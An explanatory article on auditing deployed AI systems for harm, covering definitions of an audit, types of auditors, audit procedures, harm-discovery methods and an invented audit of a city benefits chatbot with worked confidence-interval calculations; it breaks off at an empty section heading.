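# Auditing deployed AI systems for harm

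## What an AI harm audit is

An AI harm audit is an examination of an AI system against stated expectations, done to find out whether the system hurts people and to hold someone accountable if it does. Academics, journalists, regulators, consultancies and companies' own staff audit systems that rank job applicants, recommend videos, set prices or answer questions about health. They usually examine a deployed system, meaning one in real use, along with its users, settings and surrounding procedures, rather than a model that a developer is still testing.

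US health systems, for example, used a commercial algorithm to select patients for additional care. Researchers who examined it in 2019 found that it predicted how much a patient would cost, which is a poor measure of how much care the patient needs. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses, so Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*). A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The algorithm predicted cost well, so an owner who checked only that would have found no problem.

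The patients in this case suffered a harm of allocation, because they missed out on something the system helped to distribute. Systems that affect who gets a job, a loan or a place in a care programme can cause this kind of harm. Harms of representation come from how a system portrays people. For example, an image generator that reproduces stereotypes can demean a whole group without denying any member anything. Auditors can usually count allocations by recording how many people applied and how many were accepted, but to judge a portrayal they have to make an argument about what a picture or sentence conveys.

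Some harms fit neither heading well. Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), an interview with the computer scientist Danaé Metaxa, describes a test of how accurately chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about US abortion law. Accuracy averaged about 78 percent across the states, ranging from 44 percent in North Dakota to 99 percent in Vermont, and tended to be worst where the law was most restrictive. The chatbots gave users wrong answers on a matter where a mistake has serious consequences, but did not turn them down or caricature them. The researchers conservatively estimate that more than 1.3 million people could be affected at any time.

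### The definition, element by element

*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI audit as an independent assessment that measures an identified target against stated expectations, with accountability as its open or implied aim. This definition determined what counted as an audit in the paper's survey of the field, which found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, law firms, regulators and others.

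An audit needs a specific, named target. A product in use is best, but companies disclose so little that auditors sometimes test a substitute. One group wanted to audit Proctorio, which monitors students during online exams, but tested OpenCV, the open-source software that Proctorio builds on. A hypothetical model that researchers train to illustrate a point does not qualify.

Expectations can be as general as a published list of AI principles or as specific as the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign when it falls below 80 percent of the rate for the group selected most often. A criterion is a written expectation against which an auditor judges the evidence. For the health algorithm, a suitable criterion would be that patients with equal scores should be about equally sick. The definition leaves the choice of criterion open, and that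 choice can change the audit's result. The same algorithm could have passed if the criterion had been accuracy in predicting cost. For this reason, Ragnedda and Ruiu warn that an audit that starts after an institution has fixed a system's objective may certify an unequal policy.

Birhane and colleagues use "independence" to mean that the auditors are operationally distinct from the team that engineered the system, or at least that the audit process is distinct from the engineering process. Employees of the same company can meet this test.

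Accountability is the element people disagree about most. Birhane and colleagues require only that the assessment play some part in a consequential judgement about the system, and they exclude the many academic papers that study fairness in the abstract. They report that real consequences, such as a recall, a redesign or a new rule, are fairly uncommon. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of auditing standards for software that interprets DNA evidence, adopts the same definition but places the evaluation inside a larger process, in which the audited organisation faces consequences or has to act on the findings. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, holds that audits only produce information, which others must then understand and use. The weaker requirement is more workable. If consequences were part of the definition, nobody could tell whether a piece of work was an audit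 until the company had reacted, and a company could keep the work from counting as an audit by ignoring it.

### The looser usage and its origin

Many researchers use "audit" to mean a technique. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Auditing Algorithms*, define an algorithm audit as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a literature review, cites a similar earlier definition by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, in which auditors use a mock population of users to collect the outcomes of a fixed algorithm. In *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022), the auditor can be an ordinary user who writes some code to query a platform, gathers the answers and publishes an analysis.

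Work of this kind is often an audit in Birhane's sense too, but some work fits only one of the two usages. Sending a search engine ten thousand queries out of curiosity, with no expectation in mind, is an audit only in the loose sense. An inspector who reads a company's records and interviews its staff about a hiring tool, but never runs the tool, is doing an audit only in Birhane's sense. It is clearer to call the querying technique a behavioural audit and treat it as one of several ways of auditing.

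Usage may be slowly converging. The Berkman Klein Center's *auditing ai* (2026), a notice for a new open-access book, lists eleven authors, three of whom (Metaxa, Karrie Karahalios and Christian Sandvig) also wrote the 2021 paper. Diakopoulos quotes the book as defining an audit as a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the claims, expectations or standards that pertain to an AI system. This definition adds expectations, drops repeated querying and does not mention independence. Yet in the Penn Engineering interview, Metaxa still describes AI audits as a way to understand a system without direct access to its internals.

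The history of the word "audit" helps explain the disagreement. One of its sources is accountancy. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, dates modern financial auditing to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to give investors audited accounts. The client must hand over its records, and accountants check them against rules that everyone knows in advance. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) stays close to this model, defining an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with predefined standards.

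The other line goes back to tests for discrimination. Mökander dates social scientists' first audit studies to the 1950s and Penn Engineering dates them to the 1960s, while *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) credits economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, who devised tests for racial discrimination in housing in the 1970s. To test employers, researchers write pairs of equivalent job applications, give one a name that readers will take for white and the other a name they will take for Black, send them to real employers at random, and count the replies. In the best-known study, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that white-sounding names brought 50 percent more callbacks. Since the applications were otherwise alike, the difference came from the name. Researchers can also send actors to a landlord or a car dealer,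 but two people always differ in more than one respect, so it is harder to tell what caused a difference in treatment.

Sandvig and colleagues proposed applying this method to internet platforms and sketched five designs, which differ mainly in the access they need. Housing researchers wanted to know how common discrimination was across a market and drew no conclusions about particular landlords. An algorithm belongs to one company, which can be held accountable for what an audit finds, and in some countries Google alone had as much as 98 percent of the search market. Sandvig and colleagues therefore expected algorithm audits to resemble investigative reporting more than surveys, and to meet organised corporate opposition.

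Confusion over the word "audit" has practical effects in law. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* points out that an "audit" required by statute may mean a company's assessment of itself or a rigorous review by independent bodies with access to the data. A statute that doesn't define the term could result in either.

### Who audits

Auditors differ mainly in their relationship to the audited organisation, the company or public body whose system they examine. The organisation's own staff carry out an internal audit, a firm it hires carries out a commissioned audit, and people it has not commissioned carry out an outside audit. Much of the literature uses the terms first-, second- and third-party audit instead. "Internal" does not always mean an audit by the organisation's own staff. Birhane and colleagues apply it to any auditor under contract to the audited organisation,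 including hired firms. Eticas' *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide* (2023) similarly uses "internal" for second-party audits by independent auditors who work with the developers, and "adversarial" for the rest.

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, compares the advantages and limits of auditing from inside and outside a company. Staff have access to technical details, candid colleagues and unreleased plans, and they can examine a system before release, while it is still easy to change. But they need approval to pursue a question or share an answer, and companies often fail to act on bad results from internal evaluations. Journalists, academics and advocacy groups can investigate and publish what they like, but they tend to see only the public version of a system, after the harm may already have happened.

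The terms of the contract matter a good deal in a commissioned audit. Bogen compares two audits of hiring software. HireVue, which sold assessments of video interviews, hired the firm ORCAA and released its report only under a legal agreement. Readers could not tell how far the company had shaped the wording. Another vendor, pymetrics, paid academics through a research grant to their university before they delivered any results. It gave up the right to edit or suppress findings except to protect proprietary information, and the researchers published the contract and the audit protocol. Other scholars still criticised the arrangement as a conflict of interest, which suggests that good terms reduce the problem but do not remove it.

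Courts and regulators can require audits that combine company involvement with outside control. When Meta settled a US government case over discriminatory housing advertisements in 2022, it had to hire an outside reviewer to check its compliance reports against agreed metrics. Meta could propose the reviewer, but the government could object and ask the court to choose another. Bogen discusses this reviewer among the highly independent ones, despite Meta's role in hiring it, because the settlement fixed what the reviewer would check and what Meta had to disclose.

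Both commissioned and outside audits are rare in much of the world. Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing*, counted fewer than twenty published second- and third-party audits of deployed systems in Latin America, Sub-Saharan Africa and Asia Pacific over a decade, compared with hundreds of documented public-sector algorithms.

### How widely to look

Bogen's report also places assessments on a four-point spectrum, from the broadest questions to the narrowest. An *exploratory* assessment looks for any harm, including harms nobody has foreseen. A *structured* one works through a defined list, such as the rights in a human rights declaration. A *focused* one studies a single harm with whatever methods help, and a *specific* one applies a set metric or requirement.

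For the health algorithm, exploratory work might mean interviewing nurses and patients about who gets extra care. A structured assessment would cover a list of concerns that includes discrimination, privacy and safety. A focused one would examine how the data, the prediction target and doctors' use of the scores might contribute to racial disparity. A specific one would compute a number, such as the selection rate of Black patients divided by that of white patients.

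Narrow tests produce results that can be compared across systems and that companies find hard to dismiss. *Gender Shades*, a study of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph, reported error rates by gender and skin tone, and its authors credit this narrow focus with pushing three major providers to shrink the gaps. But a metric can detect only the harms that somebody thought to include, and Bogen warns against settling on one too early. Exploration can catch unforeseen harms, but its findings are easier to dispute, and it gives an organisation wide latitude to avoid looking in certain places.

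Breadth and independence vary separately, so one can place any exercise on a grid of the two. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on the same framework, Bogen rates New York City's audit law for hiring tools as high in specificity and medium to high in independence, and companies' exploratory red teaming before release as low on both.

### Neighbouring practices

In a benchmark evaluation, testers run a model through a fixed set of tasks and score it, mostly to compare it with other models. Usually the test isn't tied to a deployment and nobody is accountable for the score. The same measurement can be part of an audit if someone ties it to a system in use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes "functional audits" as benchmark evaluation extended to check whether a system still performs as intended after deployment. This is a large extension, because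 scores for a model on its own often have, in Bogen's words, "only tenuous relationships with downstream impacts".

Red teaming means attacking a system to make it misbehave. Bogen separates two aims that the term covers. To discover unknown harms, an organisation needs many different testers who are free to try whatever they like. Testing whether a particular safeguard holds requires specialists and a protocol, and only this kind of test comes with a criterion for judging the result.

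An impact assessment is closer to a forecast. The EU's AI Act, for instance, calls for fundamental rights impact assessments, which check the harms a high-risk system is likely to cause against the rights in the EU Charter. The organisation that wants to use the system typically writes the assessment, so it is not independent, but an auditor can later compare the forecast with what happened.

Certification attests that a product or an organisation meets a standard. The AI Act's conformity assessments similarly establish whether a provider has put in place required procedures such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but it doesn't have to end in a pass or a fail. The study of the health algorithm, for example, produced an explanation and a better prediction target.

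### Four hard cases

Under Birhane's definition, a bank's audit department can audit the bank's own loan-scoring system if the department did not help build the system, works from stated criteria, and reports to someone who can order changes. The public may never hear of the audit, since Birhane and colleagues count a company's legal or product team as a possible audience. Such an audit cannot give outsiders much confidence, because the bank decides what to examine and controls the findings.

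A red team that attacks a chatbot before release is harder to classify. Its work could still be an audit, because Birhane and colleagues accept audits before deployment. If the testers search freely for unexpected behaviour, they have no expectation to measure against, and their work is exploration. If they are separate from the developers, test a named safeguard against a set threshold, and can delay the release, they have audited the chatbot in Birhane's sense. Even then, they have not audited a deployed system, because no real user has used the chatbot yet. Outside testers do not always claim to be auditors, either. METR, a research organisation that has run tests with leading AI developers, cautioned in 2024 against treating those efforts as meaningful oversight.

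Suppose a woman posts that a lender offered her a far smaller credit limit than it offered her husband, and thousands of people share the post. She is independent, she names the lender, she has an expectation and she wants someone to answer. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) extends the word "auditing" to ordinary users who expose harmful behaviour in this way. But she has no measurement. As Sandvig and colleagues argue, one result from a personalised system could have any number of causes, and only systematic tests reveal a pattern. Her post is still a valuable lead, because auditors learn what to look for partly from the reports of affected people.

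Complaints have led to audits before. After American Airlines built the booking system SABRE, rival airlines noticed that their flights were missing from its search results. They compiled data on the pattern, and Penn Engineering counts this work among the earliest known AI audits. US regulators opened an investigation in 1983. American's president, Robert Crandall, told Congress that the airline had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 the regulators required operators of such systems to disclose how they ranked flights.

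The last case is a company that obtains a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and records for handling risk. This is an audit, because the certifier is independent and the criteria are explicit, but it is not an AI harm audit, because it examines the organisation's paperwork and routines. Mökander would class it as a process-oriented audit, in contrast to a technology-oriented audit, which examines a system's outputs, and he argues that a sound procedure needs both. The vendor of the health algorithm could have earned such a certificate while its product continued to rank patients by cost. A company that presents the certificate as proof of a safe product is audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look safer than anyone has shown it to be. Mökander finds the same danger in the older field of workplace safety, where audits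 that turn into box-ticking can create a false sense of security and make accidents more likely.

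## The steps of a structured audit

Researchers have written several procedures for auditing AI systems, mostly by borrowing from industries with a longer history of audits. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) draws on aerospace, medical devices and finance to design an audit that a company's own staff can carry out. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic et al., 2024) adapts financial auditing for firms that have to say whether a system complies with a law. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed et al., 2024) draws on practice instead, identifying seven stages by collecting 390 audit tools and sorting them by purpose.

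### Three procedures

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, intend their internal audit to run during development, while the company can still change the product or drop it. The audit has five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They illustrate it with an imaginary consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in a photo booth, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse.

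During scoping, the product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles the product should meet. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use, with outside experts and marginalised groups taking part. They also write a social impact assessment, which describes how the system could change people's lives and how serious the harm could be. They do little work on the system itself at this stage.

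Mapping mostly covers the organisation. Auditors record who works on the system and what each person contributes, and they interview engineers to learn what the official metrics miss. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a design could fail and decides which to address first. The smile detector would tend to fail autistic people and people from cultures with different habits of smiling. With the abuse tool, a false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead.

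In artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to gather the documents that should exist. These include a model card, which describes what a model is for and how it performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes how the data was collected. The smile detector's datasheet shows that about 78 percent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or under. If documents are missing, the auditors can write them or make the team do so.

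The auditors do most of their testing after these steps. They choose inputs that might trigger the failures on their list, for example by running varied family profiles through the abuse tool to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or class. They then grade each risk as high, medium or low, according to how likely the failure is and how much damage it would do.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles from scoping, agree a remediation plan with the engineers, and write a summary report backed by a file of every document produced so far. The photo booth company might retrain its detector on more varied faces and leave the automatic trigger off by default. The consultancy might delay or cancel the abuse tool.

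A company could produce all these documents and still ignore them. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* concedes that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests checks that paperwork alone would not satisfy. Auditors could look for records of the company's safety framework stopping or changing a decision, and for deployments that went ahead despite unresolved concerns. They could also verify that the model in production is the version that went through the safety evaluation.

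Lam and colleagues describe a procedure they call a criterion audit. It is a type of assurance audit, which follows the tradition of accountancy and ends in a formal opinion on whether an organisation meets set criteria. Lam and colleagues all work for a business that sells such audits, and they had already used the method on hiring tools in New York City. The auditor starts with a list of public criteria, each specific enough for the auditor to determine from the evidence whether the organisation meets it.

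The auditor first learns how the system works, through a questionnaire or interviews. The audited organisation then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion. Next the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, perhaps by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report states whether the organisation met each criterion and gives the overall outcome, which is also recorded in a certificate, and the auditor's final opinion.

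In this version the audited organisation tests its own system and the auditor judges the tests. Lam and colleagues also allow auditors to do the testing, and accept that this may protect better against rubber-stamping. They prefer verification because it costs less on a large scale, and because auditors who run the tests may not be independent enough to judge them. However, with verification the auditor depends on the organisation to have tested the right things.

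To limit this problem, their criteria for hiring tools require the organisation to show, in addition to statistics, that someone is accountable for bias and that it has assessed the risks. A risk assessment might show that recruiters are much more likely to contact candidates on the first page of results. An auditor checking the statistics should then ask whether the company's measure of selection takes page position into account. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) similarly combines interviews about how people built and deployed a system with an examination of its data, models and test results.

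The seven stages that Ojewale and colleagues identified begin earlier and end later. *Harms discovery* means finding out which systems are in use and which harms to investigate. *Standards identification and management* covers choosing principles and norms. Auditors then need evidence, either through *transparency infrastructure* (controlled access that the system's operator provides) or through their own *data collection*, for example by scraping pages, interviewing users or simulating them. In *performance analysis*, they test the system. *Audit communication* puts the results in a form that a wide audience can understand, and *advocacy* means organising people to get something done about them.

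*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) treats advocacy as the stage of sanctions. This seems to overstate the role of advocacy, because auditors who inform the public may bring about a sanction but cannot impose one. The seven stages are also less of a procedure than the other two. They come from grouping tools into categories, so they don't specify who should do each job, which documents to write or how much evidence is enough.

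| Task | Internal audit | Criterion audit | Seven stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a system to audit | No step | No step | Harms discovery |
| Set expectations | Scoping | Criteria drawn beforehand from a law or standard | Standards identification and management |
| Gather evidence | Mapping, artifact collection | Scoping, document submission | Transparency infrastructure, data collection |
| Test or check | Testing | Evidence verification | Performance analysis |
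| Report | Reflection: summary report | Published report, certificate | Audit communication |
| Get problems fixed | Reflection: remediation plan | No step | Advocacy |

All three call for setting expectations before testing. This order matters because an auditor who has already seen the results can pick a threshold the system meets. None has a separate stage for checking later whether a remedy worked.

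### Two ways to search for harms

Auditors who simply brainstorm about what might go wrong tend to think of harms that people like themselves would suffer. ORCAA, the firm that audited HireVue's video interviews, instead uses a table called the Ethical Matrix, adapted from a bioethics framework. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, explains how it works. The auditors choose one use of one system and list the groups it could affect as rows, giving a subgroup its own row if its concerns differ. They ask representatives of each group how the system could fail or succeed for them, and the answers become the columns.

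The auditors then rate how much each concern matters to each group, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect and how badly. They colour a cell red if someone could suffer grave harm or the system would break a hard constraint such as a law, yellow if the concern is less serious, and green if the system serves that group well. For example, if a payments company's software freezes accounts when it suspects fraud, a false alarm is a major problem for the customer and a moderate one for the company. A missed fraud hurts the company, but honest customers are indifferent to it.

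The article also applies the table to a real failure. In May 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. It planned to replace the helpline with a chatbot called Tessa, but took Tessa down the same month after users posted screenshots of harmful diet advice. ORCAA's table gives visitors with eating disorders their own row because bad advice could cause them to relapse. The cell for toxic advice in that row is red, so auditors would try to provoke such advice before launch. ORCAA argues that such an audit could have prevented the failure, but this is easier to argue in hindsight, and for this exercise ORCAA imagined the groups' concerns instead of interviewing people from them.

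An auditor must then turn each red cell into something measurable. ORCAA recommends starting with a list of sentences that begin "It would be a problem if", each about a particular group. *Dealing with High Impact AI* (2023), a statement for a US Senate forum by ORCAA's founder, O'Neil, gives a hypothetical finished criterion for student loans: average interest rates should differ by less than one percentage point between racial groups, after allowing for credit scores. O'Neil compares such limits to the red lines on cockpit dials, which pilots watch throughout a flight. *Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides for a California Assembly committee, distinguishes between warning and intervening, so a system's owner could set a lower limit that prompts a closer look and a higher one that requires action.

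The table shows who could get hurt, but little about how. Safety engineers have methods for working that out, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts one of them for AI as Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE). Its premise is that harm often comes from the way people, software and organisations interact, even when each part works acceptably. One of the paper's case studies is a Dutch system, still in development, that would warn doctors when a premature baby may be getting sepsis.

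The analysis has four steps:

1. *Losses and boundaries.* The analyst lists what people could lose. Here that includes a baby's life, staff time, a doctor's reputation and patients' privacy. The analyst also identifies the conditions that could lead to these losses, and the parts of the process that someone can control, such as data collection, model development and clinical use.
2. *Control diagram.* The analyst draws who or what directs whom, and what information comes back. If doctors are free to ignore the warning, it merely informs them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the software is partly in control of the doctors.
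3. *Unsafe control actions.* For each arrow in the diagram, the analyst asks what would happen if the action were wrong, missing, badly timed or of the wrong length. The software might raise a false alarm, or the data team might select the wrong clinical variables.
4. *Loss scenarios.* The analyst works out why an unsafe action might occur. A doctor may not understand the reason for an alarm and order the wrong test, or developers may retrain the model without updating the safeguards. The product of this step is a list of safety requirements.

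An audit that checks only the sepsis model's accuracy could find nothing wrong, although babies might still be harmed because doctors trust the warnings too much or misread them. Auditors can also use PHASE to trace a harm to whoever could have prevented it, which helps when they have to say who should fix what.

There is fairly little evidence for the method. The lead author applied it to three systems, including an automatic insulin doser and image generators for storyboards, and students in a graduate course tested the guidelines. These trials suggest that the steps work for AI, but not that they uncover more harms than a less demanding method would. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the analyst's values and choices, and that the work takes time and expertise. They suggest having several analysts work on the same system and compare their lists.

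### An invented example: a city's benefits chatbot

Suppose a city runs a chatbot that answers questions about housing, food and disability benefits in English and Spanish. The city and all the figures here are fictional, but a real New York City chatbot told users that landlords could turn away tenants on rental assistance, which is illegal.

**Harms discovery and scoping.** A charity tells the city's audit office that several Spanish-speaking clients missed out on benefits after using the chatbot. The office had no part in building it, so it can carry out an internal audit. Its auditors obtain the project's requirements, write down what the chatbot is for, and interview residents, caseworkers and managers. Part of their table looks like this:

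| Group | Wrong answer about a benefit | Shorter wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish-speaking residents | Red: they could lose income and have few other sources of advice | Green |
| English-speaking residents | Yellow: they can more easily check the answer elsewhere | Green |
| Caseworkers | Yellow: they have to handle more appeals | Green |

**Mapping.** The auditors then use PHASE to work out how a wrong answer might arise. Their diagram shows that the benefits office updates its English web pages when a rule changes, a translator updates the Spanish pages some weeks later, and a contractor loads both into the chatbot. Nobody tells the contractor when a Spanish page is out of date. In one resulting loss scenario, the chatbot gives a resident last year's income limit, and the resident doesn't apply.

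**Standards.** Before any testing, the city sets a limit of 3 percentage points on the difference between the error rates in the two languages. The auditors define an error as an answer that, under the rules in force that day, would mislead a resident about eligibility, the amount of a benefit or a deadline.

**Access and evidence.** The auditors collect the contract, the model card, earlier test results and the chatbot's logs. They draw separate random samples of 400 English and 400 Spanish questions from one month's logs and enter them into the current version of the chatbot. Two bilingual caseworkers grade every answer using a written guide, and a third settles disagreements. In a criterion audit, the city would do this work itself, and the auditor would check the sampling and watch staff repeat some of the grading.

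Internal auditors can also compare the chatbot's statements about itself with what the software did. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) demonstrates this on an AI companion called Lita by comparing users' judgements with logs and source code. The judgements show which claims people accepted, and the logs and code show which functions ran, so auditors need both to discover that people accepted a claim when the function behind it had not run. If the city's chatbot tells a resident that it has checked the latest rules, the auditors can look up whether it did.

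**Analysis.** The graders find 24 errors in English and 56 in Spanish, or 6 percent against 14 percent. The gap is 8 percentage points. A different 800 questions would have produced a somewhat different gap, so the auditors calculate a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw. They start with the standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one pair of samples to another:

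√(0.06 × 0.94 / 400 + 0.14 × 0.86 / 400) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

In samples this large, the measured gap falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true gap about 95 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval is therefore 8 plus or minus about 4.1 points, or roughly 3.9 to 12.1. If the auditors repeated the audit many times, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true gap. Even the low end of this interval is above the limit of 3, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the failure.

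Sample size affects whether an audit can reach a conclusion. With 100 questions per language and the same percentages, the interval would run from about −0.2 to 16.2, and the auditors could not say whether the chatbot met the criterion. Showing that a system passes can take more questions than showing that it fails. If the graders had found 24 errors in each language in the original sample, the gap would have been zero, but the interval would have run from −3.3 to 3.3, so the auditors still could not have ruled out a gap above 3 points. Careful auditors therefore decide in advance what happens when the interval includes values both above and below the limit.

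The interval accounts only for chance in the sampling. It would not show whether the graders were stricter in Spanish, or whether Spanish speakers ask about more complicated cases. Since the questions came from real users, the result shows that Spanish speakers get worse answers, but not that the language is the cause. To test that, the auditors could translate each question and ask it in both languages. They would then need a different calculation, because the two samples would no longer be independent.

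**Reporting.** The auditors write up the finding so that a reader can check it:

> *The chatbot does not meet the language criterion. We tested the version in use on 3 March with 400 randomly chosen residents' questions in each language. It answered 6 percent wrongly in English and 14 percent wrongly in Spanish. The gap is 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 12.1), and the limit is 3. In 31 of the 56 Spanish errors, the chatbot gave an income limit or deadline that had since changed. We did not test other languages or find out whether residents acted on the answers.*

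The full report goes to the city council with the sampling plan and grading guide. Residents get a one-page version in both languages, and the charity can use it to press for changes.

**Follow-up.** The remediation plan needs a named person and a date for each action. Some actions can't wait for a technical fix. The city can stop the chatbot from answering eligibility questions in Spanish and refer people to a bilingual caseworker. It can also search the logs for residents who received wrong answers and reopen their claims where the law allows. The lasting fix is probably organisational, since most of the Spanish errors match the loss scenario about outdated pages. The benefits office could keep each rule change out of the chatbot until both translations are ready.

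After the repair, the auditors should test again with new questions, because the contractor may have corrected only the answers in the first report. They will also need more questions than before. If the new error rates were 6 and 7 percent, they would need about 1,200 questions in each language to bring the whole confidence interval for the gap below 3 points. They should check both error rates as well as the gap, because the gap would also shrink if the English answers got worse.

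A system that passes one retest could still fail a later one. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* points out that after deployment the data can shift, users can change their behaviour in response to the system, and people can find new uses for it. The city could repeat the test every few months and whenever the contractor changes the model or the council changes a benefit.

### The criterion and the remedy

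The procedure provides no basis for setting the limit at 3 points. If the city had chosen 5, the same interval would have straddled the limit and the finding would have been inconclusive, and if it had chosen 10, the measured gap would have been within the limit. The criterion also covers only the gap between languages, so a chatbot that was wrong 14 percent of the time in both would meet it. The city might therefore want to cap the error rate in each language too, but then someone has to decide how many wrong answers about benefits are tolerable.

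Raji and colleagues raise this problem without solving it. They ask how close to parity a system's performance across groups must be, note that safety engineers usually define a tolerable level of risk, and hope that people can develop similar standards for ethics. Lam and colleagues take their criteria from a law or standard, so whoever wrote it makes the choice. Even the choice of what to adjust for in a comparison can be contentious. O'Neil's example for student loans adjusts for credit scores, but MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes that US credit scores long counted mortgage payments and ignored rent, which favoured homeowners. Past housing discrimination helped determine who owned a home. Whether a lender may use such a score to justify unequal outcomes is a question of ethics and policy that statistics can't answer.

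Auditors also cannot compel a remedy unless someone gives them that power. ORCAA holds that an auditor's job is to locate and measure problems, and that an organisation's leaders must decide whether to use the system at all. The internal procedure also leaves the decision to the leadership, after the auditors make their recommendations. A law that requires an audit may not change this. Lam and colleagues point out that New York City's law on hiring tools requires an audit and a published summary, but does not require the tool to pass. In the invented city, the audit office can publish its finding, but only the council or the head of the benefits office can order the Spanish service to stop. If the contract does not cover error rates, the contractor may be entitled to charge for the repair.

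## What auditors can learn with different kinds of access

The auditors of the invented city chatbot could read its logs and contract because they worked for the city. Most outside auditors have only black-box access. They can send inputs to a system and see the outputs, but cannot see its code, data or model internals. Auditors with white-box access can also inspect the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and activations (the intermediate results it computes for an input). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box access" for a partial view of the internals and "outside-the-box access" for information about how people built and run the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results.

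These labels are not consistent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), for instance, treats logs as grey-box evidence and training data as white-box evidence. Stating exactly what an auditor could see is therefore clearer than using a label. Even staff with the deepest technical access can miss things, because users and outside researchers often observe behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests (*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*).

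### Evidence that outsiders can collect

**Public outputs** show what a system has produced, and sometimes whom it has harmed. *Can AI be Auditable?* describes a 2016 investigation in which journalists compared scores from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, with what defendants went on to do. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled Black defendants high-risk at roughly twice the rate of white defendants. The scores did not reveal how COMPAS weighed its inputs, and the vendor kept that secret. Public records can also leave out the cases an auditor is looking for. TikTok's public library of commercial content covers only ads that companies pay TikTok to show and posts that creators have labelled as commercial, so it omits promotions that creators have not disclosed.

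**Paired inputs** differ in one respect, like the job applications with different names, and can show whether that difference changes how a system treats people. For example, an auditor can test how a platform distributes advertising by buying two ads for the same audience at the same time, one that the platform might steer towards men and one that it might steer towards women, and comparing who sees them. Paired tests do not show how often such cases arise in real use, or which part of the system is responsible. Many AI systems give different answers to the same question, and a company may update its system during a test, so auditors should repeat each pair many times and mix up the order.

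**Simulated user accounts**, or sock puppets, help when the output depends on a user's history. Software runs each account according to a script, so the auditor can see what the system shows to a person with a given age, location or habit. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an audit that ran 120 such accounts on X during the 2024 US presidential election. The audit found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X recommended posts to people who did not follow the author. Simulated accounts cannot show how many real people have the same experience, and their scripted behavior is much simpler than a real person's.

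Personalisation can distort these tests, because an account's past activity may affect what it sees next. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once, set its browser to Kyrgyz and ran it on a machine inside the country. A platform may also recognise the accounts as fake. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) gave its accounts residential US internet addresses with matching languages and time zones, and checked them against bot detectors.

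Such precautions do not always work. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), which reran earlier studies, reports that TikTok banned five accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the audit could not run. The researchers also found that TikTok's records lacked the likes and follows of most accounts that used the website, although those accounts' watch histories were almost complete. An auditor who did not check might conclude that the algorithm ignores likes when it had never received them. The earlier findings were hard to reproduce and quickly went out of date.

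A newer approach uses AI agents to operate the accounts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) takes its personas from survey data and compares results within each persona to cancel out the agent's own biases, which works only if those biases are the same in both conditions.

**Data donated by users** shows what real people see and do. *AutoLike* (2025) describes a study that used records from 347 TikTok users to measure how often they liked videos and how much of each video they watched. With donated data, it is hard to separate the platform's choices from the user's, since someone with a feed full of diet videos may have searched for them. People who volunteer their data may also differ from those who don't.

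### Evidence that companies hold

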